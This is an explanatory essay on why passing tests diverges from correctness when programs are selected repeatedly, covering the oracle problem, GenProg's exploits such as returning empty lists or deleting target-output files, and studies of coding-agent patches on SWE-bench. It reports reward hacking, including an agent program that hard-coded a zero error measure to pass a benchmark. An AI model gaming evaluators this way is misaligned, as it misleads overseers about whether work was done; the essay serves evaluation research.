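# How test results and other execution signals diverge from correctness under repeated selection

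## What execution signals can and cannot say about correctness

Execution-based selection produces software by automatically generating many versions of a program, running them, and keeping the versions whose runs look right. An automated program repair tool, for example, tries many small edits to a buggy program and keeps one that makes the failing tests pass. Other systems draw hundreds of answers to a programming problem from a language model (a neural network trained on text), evolve an algorithm over many generations, or let a software agent rewrite its own instructions. Some developers also train the language model itself on the results, rewarding it for code that passes. These systems seldom measure whether the surviving program is correct, and instead select repeatedly for something easier to measure that usually accompanies correctness, such as a clean exit or a passed test.

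A *variant* is one automatically generated candidate, which may be a program, a patch, or part of an agent such as a prompt or a skill. An *execution signal* is anything you can observe by running the variant, including its exit code, error messages, test results and any measured score. *Correctness* means that the variant does what the specification or the user's intent requires on every relevant input, including untested ones. The *evaluator* consists of the tests, scripts and scoring code that turn a run into a number or a decision to accept or reject. A *selection loop* generates variants, scores them with the evaluator, keeps some and builds the next ones from those. Researchers in program repair call a variant *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Developers often divide their tests into *visible tests*, which guide the loop, and *held-out tests*,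 which are kept out of the loop to check the result.

A plausible variant can be wrong for several reasons. The tests may be too weak to separate a right program from a wrong one. The score may be noisy, so a variant may win through a lucky run. The amount by which the best observed score overstates the winner's true quality is called the *winner's bias*. The variant may also be an *evaluator exploit*, which scores well through a gap in the evaluator instead of by doing the task. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for raising the measured reward without achieving the goal, and writers disagree on whether it has to be deliberate. People often confuse these causes, but they need different fixes, since adding tests does little about noise and averaging over more runs does nothing about an exploit.

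### The test oracle problem

Running a program shows what it does, but someone or something still has to decide whether that behaviour is right. Testers call whatever makes the decision a *test oracle*, and often no good one exists. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they have no oracle or if working out the right answer is too hard in practice. A clear example is a program that computes a quantity nobody has computed before, since there is no known answer to check its output against.

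*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorts their oracles by origin. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification (317 publications). A derived oracle comes from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs (sorting a list and sorting its reverse should give the same result); 245 publications cover this type. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the task, because it detects events that are faults in almost any program, such as crashes and deadlocks (76 publications). The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge. Exit codes and crash checks, the easiest signals for a selection loop to obtain, are implicit oracles.

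Formally, Barr and colleagues write an oracle as a partial function D from a sequence of test activities (stimuli and observed responses) to true or false. "Partial" means that for some sequences the oracle gives no verdict. They then posit a ground-truth oracle G that always gives the right answer, which nobody can have outside trivial cases, and define two properties against it:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it never accepts wrong behaviour.
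- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it never rejects right behaviour.

In general, a real oracle cannot be both sound and complete. An oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful.

These definitions cover only the runs somebody made, but correctness depends on every possible run. So a wrong program can pass because the oracle misjudges a run, or because nobody made a run that would fail.

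### A sorting function and six kinds of check

Suppose a function should return its input numbers in ascending order, but a faulty version always returns an empty list. A script that calls this version raises no error and exits with code 0. The output also passes a check that it is in order, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' accounts of evolving programs, describes an evaluation of the repair tool GenProg at MIT Lincoln Labs. GenProg evolves patches, and the more tests a patched program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. The researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as in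 order. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a search with no notion of cheating can produce a program that passes the tests without sorting, merely by counting passed tests.

The weakest signal in common use is the exit code, the number a process returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means that the process reports no failure, but a program can return 0 even when it has failed. For example, a sorting script that prints an error message and carries on can still end with 0 although the sort never ran. A crash check would catch that script because it also looks for uncaught exceptions, memory faults, error messages in the log, and runs that exceed a time limit. It still misses any program that returns wrong output without triggering one of these, such as a sorting program that returns an empty list, its input unchanged, or the same three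 numbers every time.

A property check tests a condition that every right output must satisfy, such as "the output is in order" for a sorting function. Adding conditions shrinks the set of wrong programs that pass. If the output must also be as long as the input, an empty list no longer passes, but a function that returns as many zeros as it received numbers does. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, the zeros fail, but the answer [1, 1, 2] to the input [2, 1, 2] passes because it is in order, has three entries, and contains the values 1 and 2. The check determines the right output only if it also compares how often each value occurs. For sorting, a few lines of code can do all this, and the resulting oracle is sound and complete for any single run, but few tasks have a specification that short.

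Example tests compare a function's output with an answer written in advance. For a sorting function, [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns an empty list fails this test. A function that drops duplicates passes if no example contains any, and one that compares numbers as text, and so puts 10 before 9, passes if the examples use only single digits. A function that returns stored answers for the example inputs also passes.

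Comparison with a reference program replaces written answers with a trusted program's output, so the evaluator can try thousands of random inputs. A variant can no longer pass by storing answers unless its code can anticipate the inputs. The comparison still misses faults that the reference shares and faults on inputs that the random generator rarely produces, such as very long lists. It also adds components that a variant can interfere with. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues report, the fitness function compared each program's output with target outputs in text files. One variant deleted the files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test code gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers.

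A formal proof covers every input, so it is a strong remedy where a full specification exists. However, it shows only that a program satisfies its specification, which may itself be flawed. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof also does not cover running time or memory use unless the specification includes them.

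A pass rule can accept incorrect work even when a good proof check has caught the error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReviveBench, a benchmark in which coding agents restore old software or rebuild engineering tools from specifications. One task is to write a logic synthesizer, a program that turns a hardware description into a circuit. A solver then either proves the circuit equivalent to the description or finds a counterexample. The pass rule required success on 90% of the 13 designs, so 12 were enough, and a synthesizer passed even though the solver had found a counterexample for one of its circuits.

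### Why some wrong program passes any finite test set

The function with stored answers is one example of a general result. For any finite set of tests, some wrong program passes all of them. The argument depends on these premises.

1. The evaluator runs the variant on a finite set D of inputs.
2. It accepts the variant if the output is right on every input in D. (This grants it a perfect oracle, so that no wrong output gets past.)
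3. At least one relevant input x\* lies outside D, and at least one possible output for x\* is wrong.
4. The programming language can express a finite table and a conditional.
5. The evaluator takes account of outputs only, and not of the code.

By premise 4, there is a program that stores the right output for each input in D and returns a wrong output for every other input. The evaluator accepts this program by premises 1, 2 and 5, even though it is wrong by premise 3. Adding more tests increases the number of stored outputs, but the same argument still applies.

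A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit has 1,024 possible inputs. If the tests cover 1,000 of them, a passing function can return either bit on each of the other 24. So 2^24, or 16,777,216, different functions pass the tests, and only one of them is correct.

The conclusion can fail only if one of the premises fails. Exhaustive testing makes premise 3 false, but it is feasible only for small inputs such as ten bits, not for lists of numbers. With fresh random tests the argument still holds, since some wrong program passes whichever tests are drawn, but a loop is much less likely to reach that program by memorising. Premise 5 no longer holds if a reviewer reads the code. A limit on program length excludes the big table but still allows other wrong programs. For example, a correct sorter with an added exception for lists of exactly 5,003 entries is short, and it passes any suite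 that contains no list of that length.

Premise 4 matters more than it seems to. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) studied a fragment of LISP whose programs can only take nested lists apart and put the pieces back together, with no conditionals. They proved that two such programs agree everywhere if they agree on a single input on which both are defined, provided that all the elements of that input are different and that neither program needlessly rebuilds pairs it has just split. One test is enough because each piece of the output can be traced to its place in the input. The fragment is too limited to express a lookup table, or much else. Budd and colleagues note that for all but trivial classes of programs, no general procedure can decide whether a program that is correct on a given test set D must be correct everywhere.

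All of this establishes that wrong passing programs exist. It leaves open how often a real generator produces one, which is an empirical matter.

### Why tests work in ordinary practice

Software engineers rely on finite tests every day, mostly with success, because the programs they test come from people trying to write correct ones. A programmer asked to write a sort function does not hand in a lookup table that is right on the tested inputs and wrong on all others. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective at uncovering much more complex ones, which they called the *coupling effect*.

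Two years later Budd and colleagues joined it to the *competent programmer hypothesis*. A program P computes a function P\*, which may differ from the function f that its author intended. Testers would like to conclude that P\* = f if P(x) = f(x) for every x in the test set D. Budd and colleagues conclude only that either P\* = f or P is "pathological". A program written by a competent programmer who understands the task well is not pathological, and is either correct or close to a correct program.

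*Mutation testing* turns the hypothesis into a method. The tester looks for test data on which P always gives the right output, and on which every neighbour (a program close to P) that is not equivalent to P differs from it at least once. Each of those neighbours is wrong, because P is right on the input where they differ. So if P or one of its neighbours is correct, P is correct. There are usually too many neighbours to check, so the tester uses only *mutants*, copies of P with one small change each. This relies on the coupling effect, by which test data that expose the mutants should also expose the other neighbours.

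An example in the same paper shows how this can happen. Earlier researchers had planted an error in a FORTRAN routine from an IBM statistics library that made one line read the wrong array entry. One mutant of the routine replaced a variable with the constant 1 in a comparison elsewhere. Telling that mutant from the original requires an input in which a certain bound is less than 1, and such an input also exposes the planted error by making the routine reach outside an array. Coupling has limits, though. Budd and colleagues also give two decision tables, each with four yes/no conditions, that agree on eight test inputs but differ on another, even though those eight inputs eliminate all the mutants of one table.

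Both assumptions concern where faults come from: the programmer was trying to do the task, and the remaining mistakes arose without regard to the tests. A selection loop can violate both. Its generator may produce programs unlike anything a person would write, and the loop keeps those that pass, for whatever reason. Mutation testing holds the program fixed and improves the test data until the near misses fail, whereas a selection loop usually holds the test data fixed and changes the program until it passes.

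Lehman and colleagues attribute GenProg's odd results to the fact that people write test cases with human coders in mind. In one project, the fitness function limited processor time to stop runaway computations, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. A human programmer would be unlikely to make that mistake in a repair. In all these cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or forbade certain behaviour, and they eventually got working repairs.

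How far a loop breaks the assumptions depends on its generator. A language model trained on human code mostly writes programs that attempt the task, so a single draw from it probably resembles the work of a fairly competent programmer, including the mistakes. The resemblance should weaken as the loop discards more variants per survivor, runs for more rounds, or shows the generator the tests. Budd and colleagues had a related worry about their own tool, so they designed "beat the system" experiments, in which a highly skilled person tries to get errors of various types past it. They reasoned that if the expert cannot get a type of error through, ordinary users will not do so by accident. A selection loop subjects tests that were adequate for accidental errors to conditions closer to those of the expert's experiment.

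This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In ordinary software, passing tests and correctness go together because both result from the author trying to solve the problem. Selecting programs that pass also favours any other way of passing, which weakens the link. Lehman and colleagues cite the law and the similar Campbell's law in discussing evolved programs, and add that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly a measure degrades or how much selection it takes. Selecting on an imperfect measure can improve true quality for a long time, and it can fail in several ways, some of which involve no loophole.

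### Errors in both directions

An evaluator makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong variant and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. The *false acceptance rate* is the probability P(accept | wrong). Work on language models usually calls a false acceptance a false positive, while *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss and calls a false rejection a false alarm. A test result is *flaky* if the same variant sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same test.

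The user of a selection loop mostly wants to know the *acceptance precision*, P(correct | accept), which is the probability that an accepted variant is correct. A low false acceptance rate does not guarantee high precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variants are correct, and the evaluator accepts all 10 along with 1% of the 990 wrong ones. It then accepts about ten wrong variants, so an accepted variant is correct about half the time.

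Tests commonly reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports such rejections among large numbers of solutions sampled from the language models of that time. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, which uses real issues from GitHub projects and checks a model's edits with each project's own unit tests. For 11.3% of the problems, the test suites were flaky, meaning they could give different results for the same code, and they occasionally rejected even the benchmark's reference solution. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items, but some of the models' solutions didn't and passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order. Whether those solutions are wrong depends on whether anyone needed the items sorted, which a test result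 can't establish. Removing the problems with flaky tests left the paper's results much the same, so flakiness did not account for the gains it reported.

CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, had a different fault, which was that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several right answers, but their tests accept only one. Other tests used inputs made by automatically changing existing ones, and some of these inputs broke the rules of the problem, for instance by supplying a zero where the description specifies a positive number. To pass the tests on such problems, a variant has to be correct and also happen to match the recorded output, so drawing more samples partly just gives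 more chances of a match. A wrong reference answer has the same effect, even when no code is run. In a sample of 128 school mathematics problems, one had an incorrect recorded answer, and it was the only problem on which none of a 70-billion-parameter model's 10,000 attempts was marked correct.

ReviveBench provides the most detailed recent record of evaluator defects. Its evaluators are hidden from the agents, and Liu and colleagues calibrated them against established tools, the software's original environment or their own reference programs. They still logged 28 defects, of which 24 made the evaluators reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, they initially blamed the model.

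Liu and colleagues solved every case by the method that the specification prescribed and found four tolerances that this method did not meet. Elsewhere, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, the reference answers came from the reference program itself, so calibration compared the program with its own output and showed perfect agreement despite a timing error. The error was found only when three models wrote identical logs one step earlier than the reference. Agreement among variants can suggest that a reference is wrong but doesn't prove it. In one case, four variants agreed on a polygon's area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The mismatch arose because the generating and grading code used different conventions for area.

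The more serious of the two false acceptances occurred in a fluid-flow simulation task. The evaluator gave full marks to a 134-line program with no computational grid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded zero for an error measure that a real solver has to compute. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by copying the program's workspace, renaming one output field and running the evaluator again. Every check passed because the evaluator accepted the reported number without recomputing it. The three strongest models had written real solvers for the same task, but their scores could not show this.

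The ratio of 24 to two is poor evidence that false acceptance is rare. Liu and colleagues present the counts as a history of their audit, and false acceptances are harder to find than false rejections. When several capable models fail a test in the same way, someone investigates. A false acceptance looks like a success, so it is found only if someone inspects a program that has already passed.

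## How often programs that pass their tests are wrong

Researchers need a stricter check than the available tests to count how many plausible programs (those that pass these tests) are wrong. Some write more tests. Others compare the program with a human-written fix, read the code, or ask the project's maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into it) whether they would merge the change. These checks differ in what they count as wrong, so the measured share of wrong programs depends partly on which one researchers use.

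Studies of this kind start from programs that have already passed some set of tests, so they measure acceptance precision and reveal little about the false acceptance rate.

### GenProg and the 2015 re-examination

In the best-known early case, the repair tool GenProg "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) presents the tool as a method for repairing existing software without a formal specification. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues) describes an earlier version.

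1. The user supplies a buggy program, at least one test that triggers the bug, and other tests for behaviour that the program must keep.
2. GenProg produces many variants by making small random changes to the code, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program.
3. It runs the tests on each variant. The more tests a variant passes, the likelier GenProg is to build further variants from it.
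4. When a variant passes every test, GenProg strips out the changes that the variant can do without and reports the rest as a patch.

The tests are GenProg's only information about what the program should do. In its largest early evaluation, the developers ran it on 105 defects from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 test cases. They reported repairing 55 of the defects at an average cost of $7.32 each, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), an award notice from a society for evolutionary computation.

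In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined these patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, ran the patched program on the original test inputs, and compared its output with the correct output. They then checked whether each plausible patch removed the defect.

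| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repair two of the 105 defects. About 95% of its plausible patches are wrong, and nearly three quarters of the reported patches were not even plausible.

Because of faults in the evaluator, 304 of the 414 patches were counted as repairs even though they were implausible. These patches gave wrong output on inputs already in the test suite, but the test scripts did not check the output. For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0. GenProg's developers reported 155 patches for libtiff, of which 137 were implausible.

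The developers of the programming language PHP test its interpreter with a script written in PHP. GenProg's test harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so the interpreter being tested was also running the test. The harness discarded the lower eight bits of the exit status and accepted the patch if the remaining bits were zero. A patched interpreter could pass by crashing the script with a memory fault, or by making it exit with 0 after a failed test. Only 29 of the PHP patches actually passed all the tests.

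Most of the 110 plausible patches were instead wrong because the tests covered too little. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made the whole suite pass. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow (a number growing too large for its storage). No test needed the check to work, so the patches removed it. This reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

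Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting statements, forcing a branch to go one way, or inserting an early return. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. GenProg, which can also add code, found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Since Kali did at least as well without adding functionality, passing the tests was poor evidence on this benchmark that a patch had repaired the defect.

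Stronger tests did not help GenProg find better patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those two defects, it produced no patches. One possible reason is that GenProg's small edits rarely include a correct repair. Another is that the unpatched program usually fails only one test, so a patch that gets closer to a repair scores no higher and the search becomes close to random. Better tests can raise acceptance precision by rejecting more programs, but the generator must still be able to produce a correct one.

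The verdicts are fairly secure, because Qi and colleagues supply a test case that exposes the fault in each wrong patch. A sceptic can run it instead of trusting their reading of the code. The 95% figure is harder to apply to other tools, because it depends on how rarely GenProg wrote a correct patch. The benchmark was also odd, since by their count 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs.

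### Held-out tests and disagreement among human judges

In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) criticised earlier evaluations for using the same tests to repair a program and to judge the result. This cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that *overfits*, meaning that it passes the tests without solving the general problem. They used one test suite to generate patches and an independent one to judge them. They also measured how the outcome varied with the coverage and origin of the tests and the initial quality of the program.

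For programs that already passed most tests, Smith and colleagues found that the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them, which makes sense because a nearly correct program has little left to repair and a lot of working behaviour to damage. Novice developers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than they did. Overfitting is therefore not unique to random search, although novices are a lenient standard for a repair tool.

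Writing an independent test suite by hand takes work. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) instead generated tests from the human fixes. They collected 638 patches that 14 repair systems had produced for Defects4J, a set of real faults in Java programs. Two test generators ran the human-fixed programs on random inputs and recorded their behaviour as 4,477,707 tests. Ye and colleagues classed a patch as wrong if it failed any of the tests for its program.

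This random testing method caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged wrong by reading them. It also exposed ten wrong patches that the developers of the repair tools had classed as correct. Ye and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of 2.3% (6 of 257 patches). Some false alarms occurred because the generated inputs broke conditions that the program relies on. In three cases, the human fix was imperfect or included an optimisation that the patch did not need to copy.

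Reading the code is not a reliable final check either. Three repair tools, Arja, DeepRepair and JGenProg, produced the same patch for a fault in a charting library. Arja's analysts called it correct, DeepRepair's called it wrong, and JGenProg's could not decide. In a separate study, a panel of outside experts also called it wrong. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch by email with the developers of DeepRepair and JGenProg, who eventually agreed that it was correct, contrary to the most common earlier verdict.

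### Coding agents and the tests that a benchmark leaves out

Recent evidence mostly concerns coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers screened for quality. For each task, the benchmark runs tests from the pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolved the issue.

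Unlike GenProg, the agents cannot see these tests while they work, so the error rates are for programs that passed without the agent using the tests to search for a solution. Developers may still have tuned their agents on benchmark scores. A loop that selected programs directly on the same tests could have a higher error rate among those that pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request, so it can miss damage that a patch does elsewhere in the project. The researchers instead ran all the project's test files. They set aside tests of coding conventions and, to exclude flaky tests, reran the human fix 20 times on each test that showed a difference. Of the 877 patches,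 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed, which lowered the agents' average success rate by 4.5 percentage points.

This figure is hard to dispute, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. In one case, a patch changed how the web framework Django writes session data in an old format. The patch passed the tests the benchmark ran but failed another test, because its output did not work with the existing function that reads the format.

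### When a patch behaves differently from the human fix

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that even the full test suite misses. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the human fix and the surrounding code, and prompts the model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

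Two programs can behave differently and both be acceptable, so 29.6% is not an error rate. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly treated whole-number coordinates as imaginary and raised an error when creating a point. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch, like many of GenProg's, removed the error by disabling a check. It skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would also allow points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

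Comparing a patch with a human fix can mislead, as the four correct patches show. In two cases the human fix included a change unrelated to the issue, and in the other two the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The undecided cases are harder because the issue does not specify what the program should do. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file because one part, the canvas, could not be saved. The agent's patch removed the canvas on saving and left it empty on loading, while the human fix kept it available after loading. Nothing in the issue required this, so neither the agent nor Wang and colleagues, who judged the patch, could have known from the issue alone that it was needed.

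From this sample they estimate that 11.0% of all the passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by a little over six points. The estimate includes 23 patches that failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff had found no difference. It counts only patches that are certainly wrong, so every undecided patch is treated as if it were right. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%:

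(73/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 0.31

Most of the difference between 11% and 31% comes from behaviour that nobody specified, and more testing can't narrow it until someone decides what the software should do. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

### When stronger tests reject a patch

PatchDiff writes new tests for each patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthened the tests for each task, then ran the new suite on every agent's patch. Its method has two stages.

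In the first stage, a language model writes extra tests using the issue, the human fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any test that depends on a detail of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any the suite does not cover.

The second stage is a form of mutation testing. The model writes altered versions of the human fix that are meant to contain a subtle error but still pass the tests. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the fix, and the system adds tests to reject those that do. If a version behaves the same as the fix but fails a test, the system relaxes that test. In one task, a file reader had to accept the keyword "NO" in any capitalization. An altered version that accepted only "NO" and "no" passed the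 existing tests because none of them used "No".

Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The top agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%. A low count of wrong programs may therefore only reflect inadequate testing.

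The changes in rank are weaker evidence than the changes in score. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them. UTBoost lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average and still changed the ranks of 24 agents.

The tests were no better in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved only 45.89% of all tasks. Yu and colleagues also tried 150 of these tasks, and in 97 of them at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Scores fell by 16.46 points on average.

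The main objection to these results is that new tests can require behaviour that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found this problem in 53. One issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain values. The human fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every other patch to do the same. Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before reporting their main result. Without those tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total, so the overall finding does not depend on the corrections.

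The remaining rejections may not all be fair. The paper's lead example involves a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that omit this step fail a new test that uses a whole number as the password. The conversion is sensible because such a password would otherwise cause an error, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention passwords that aren't text. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the 25 patches are wrong or are acceptable responses to an incomplete request.

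Other rejections are much easier to defend, including those of two patches that had passed the original tests. The first was for Sphinx, a documentation tool that has to turn parsed Python code back into text. The patch turned the valid expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The second was for an issue that asked Django to show a "Save as new" button if the user had permission to add records, instead of checking for permission to change them as it had before. The agent's patch required both permissions, so it hid the button from some of the users the change was meant for.

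Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Wrong logic was the most common type, followed by fixes that covered only part of the problem (Yu and colleagues, ICML 2026). The published categories do not include correct patches, so this exercise does not measure how often the new tests reject correct work. Wang and colleagues could not decide whether two thirds of the patches they inspected were correct, which suggests that some of the 2,184 rejections would also be open to dispute. The 19.78% is best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter standard, and the share that is certainly wrong is probably lower.

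### When a maintainer declines to merge

Maintainers can judge qualities that are hard to express as tests, such as whether a change fits the rest of the code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

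METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that these projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary even for work a project once approved. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the rates at which the models passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

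The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good patches from models as often as they rejected the human ones. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 13 points either way, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted merge rate would be about 41%, still about 16 points below the test result. Noise in the reviews could change the size of the gap considerably but is unlikely to account for all of it.

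Reviewers can refuse to merge a correct program, so the merge gap can't be converted directly into an error rate. METR asked reviewers for their main reason and offered three: the patch did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the first two concern correctness. The mix of reasons also varied between models. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

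METR also used a more forgiving measure that counted a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so small flaws and differences of taste may explain part of the original gap. The rest reflects patches that the maintainers thought needed more substantial work, though that work could include rewriting code that gave the right output.

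The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and suggests that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. It found weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

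The maintainers in METR's study may also have approved some faulty patches. They could not run the projects' automated checks, and METR had told them that the patches passed a set of tests. They could therefore have missed faults that are hard to see by reading, like the ones Wang and colleagues found by running the rest of the developers' tests.

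## Sampling until a program passes

Studies of programs that have already passed their tests rarely record how many attempts each one took. A program that passed on the hundredth attempt may be less trustworthy than one that passed on the first, depending on where the extra attempts went. This is true even in the simplest form of selection, in which a language model writes independent answers to a task, an evaluator accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted answer.

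### Success after N samples

Three rates describe a task:

- p, the solve rate, is the probability that a single sample is correct.
- t, the true acceptance rate, is P(accept | correct).
- f, the false acceptance rate, is P(accept | wrong).

A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The evaluator therefore accepts a sample with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

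Suppose the system draws up to N samples and submits the first one that the evaluator accepts. For the nth sample to become a correct submission, the evaluator must reject the n − 1 samples before it, and the nth must be correct and accepted. This has probability (1 − s)^(n−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for n = 1 to N gives a geometric series:

P(correct submission) = a[1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)] = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

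*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that draws all N samples and then picks an accepted one at random. The proof gives each sample a random arrival time, so picking at random among the accepted samples is the same as taking the earliest. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses this formula to allocate a sampling budget, with the rates estimated from a small labelled trial.

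The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the acceptance precision, P(correct | accept), and it is the ceiling on success. It is easier to interpret as odds:

P(correct | accept) / P(wrong | accept) = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, where f is the false acceptance rate. If t = 1 and f = 0.02, the factor is 50. For a task that the model solves half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 50:1, and the ceiling is 98%. For a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:20, and the ceiling is 4.8%. Raising that ceiling to 50% would require f to fall to about 0.001.

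False acceptances also make hard tasks seem to need fewer samples than they do. The expected number of samples until the evaluator accepts one is 1/s. For the one-in-a-thousand task, this is 1,000 with a perfect evaluator but about 48 with f = 0.02, because the evaluator usually accepts a wrong program before a correct one is sampled.

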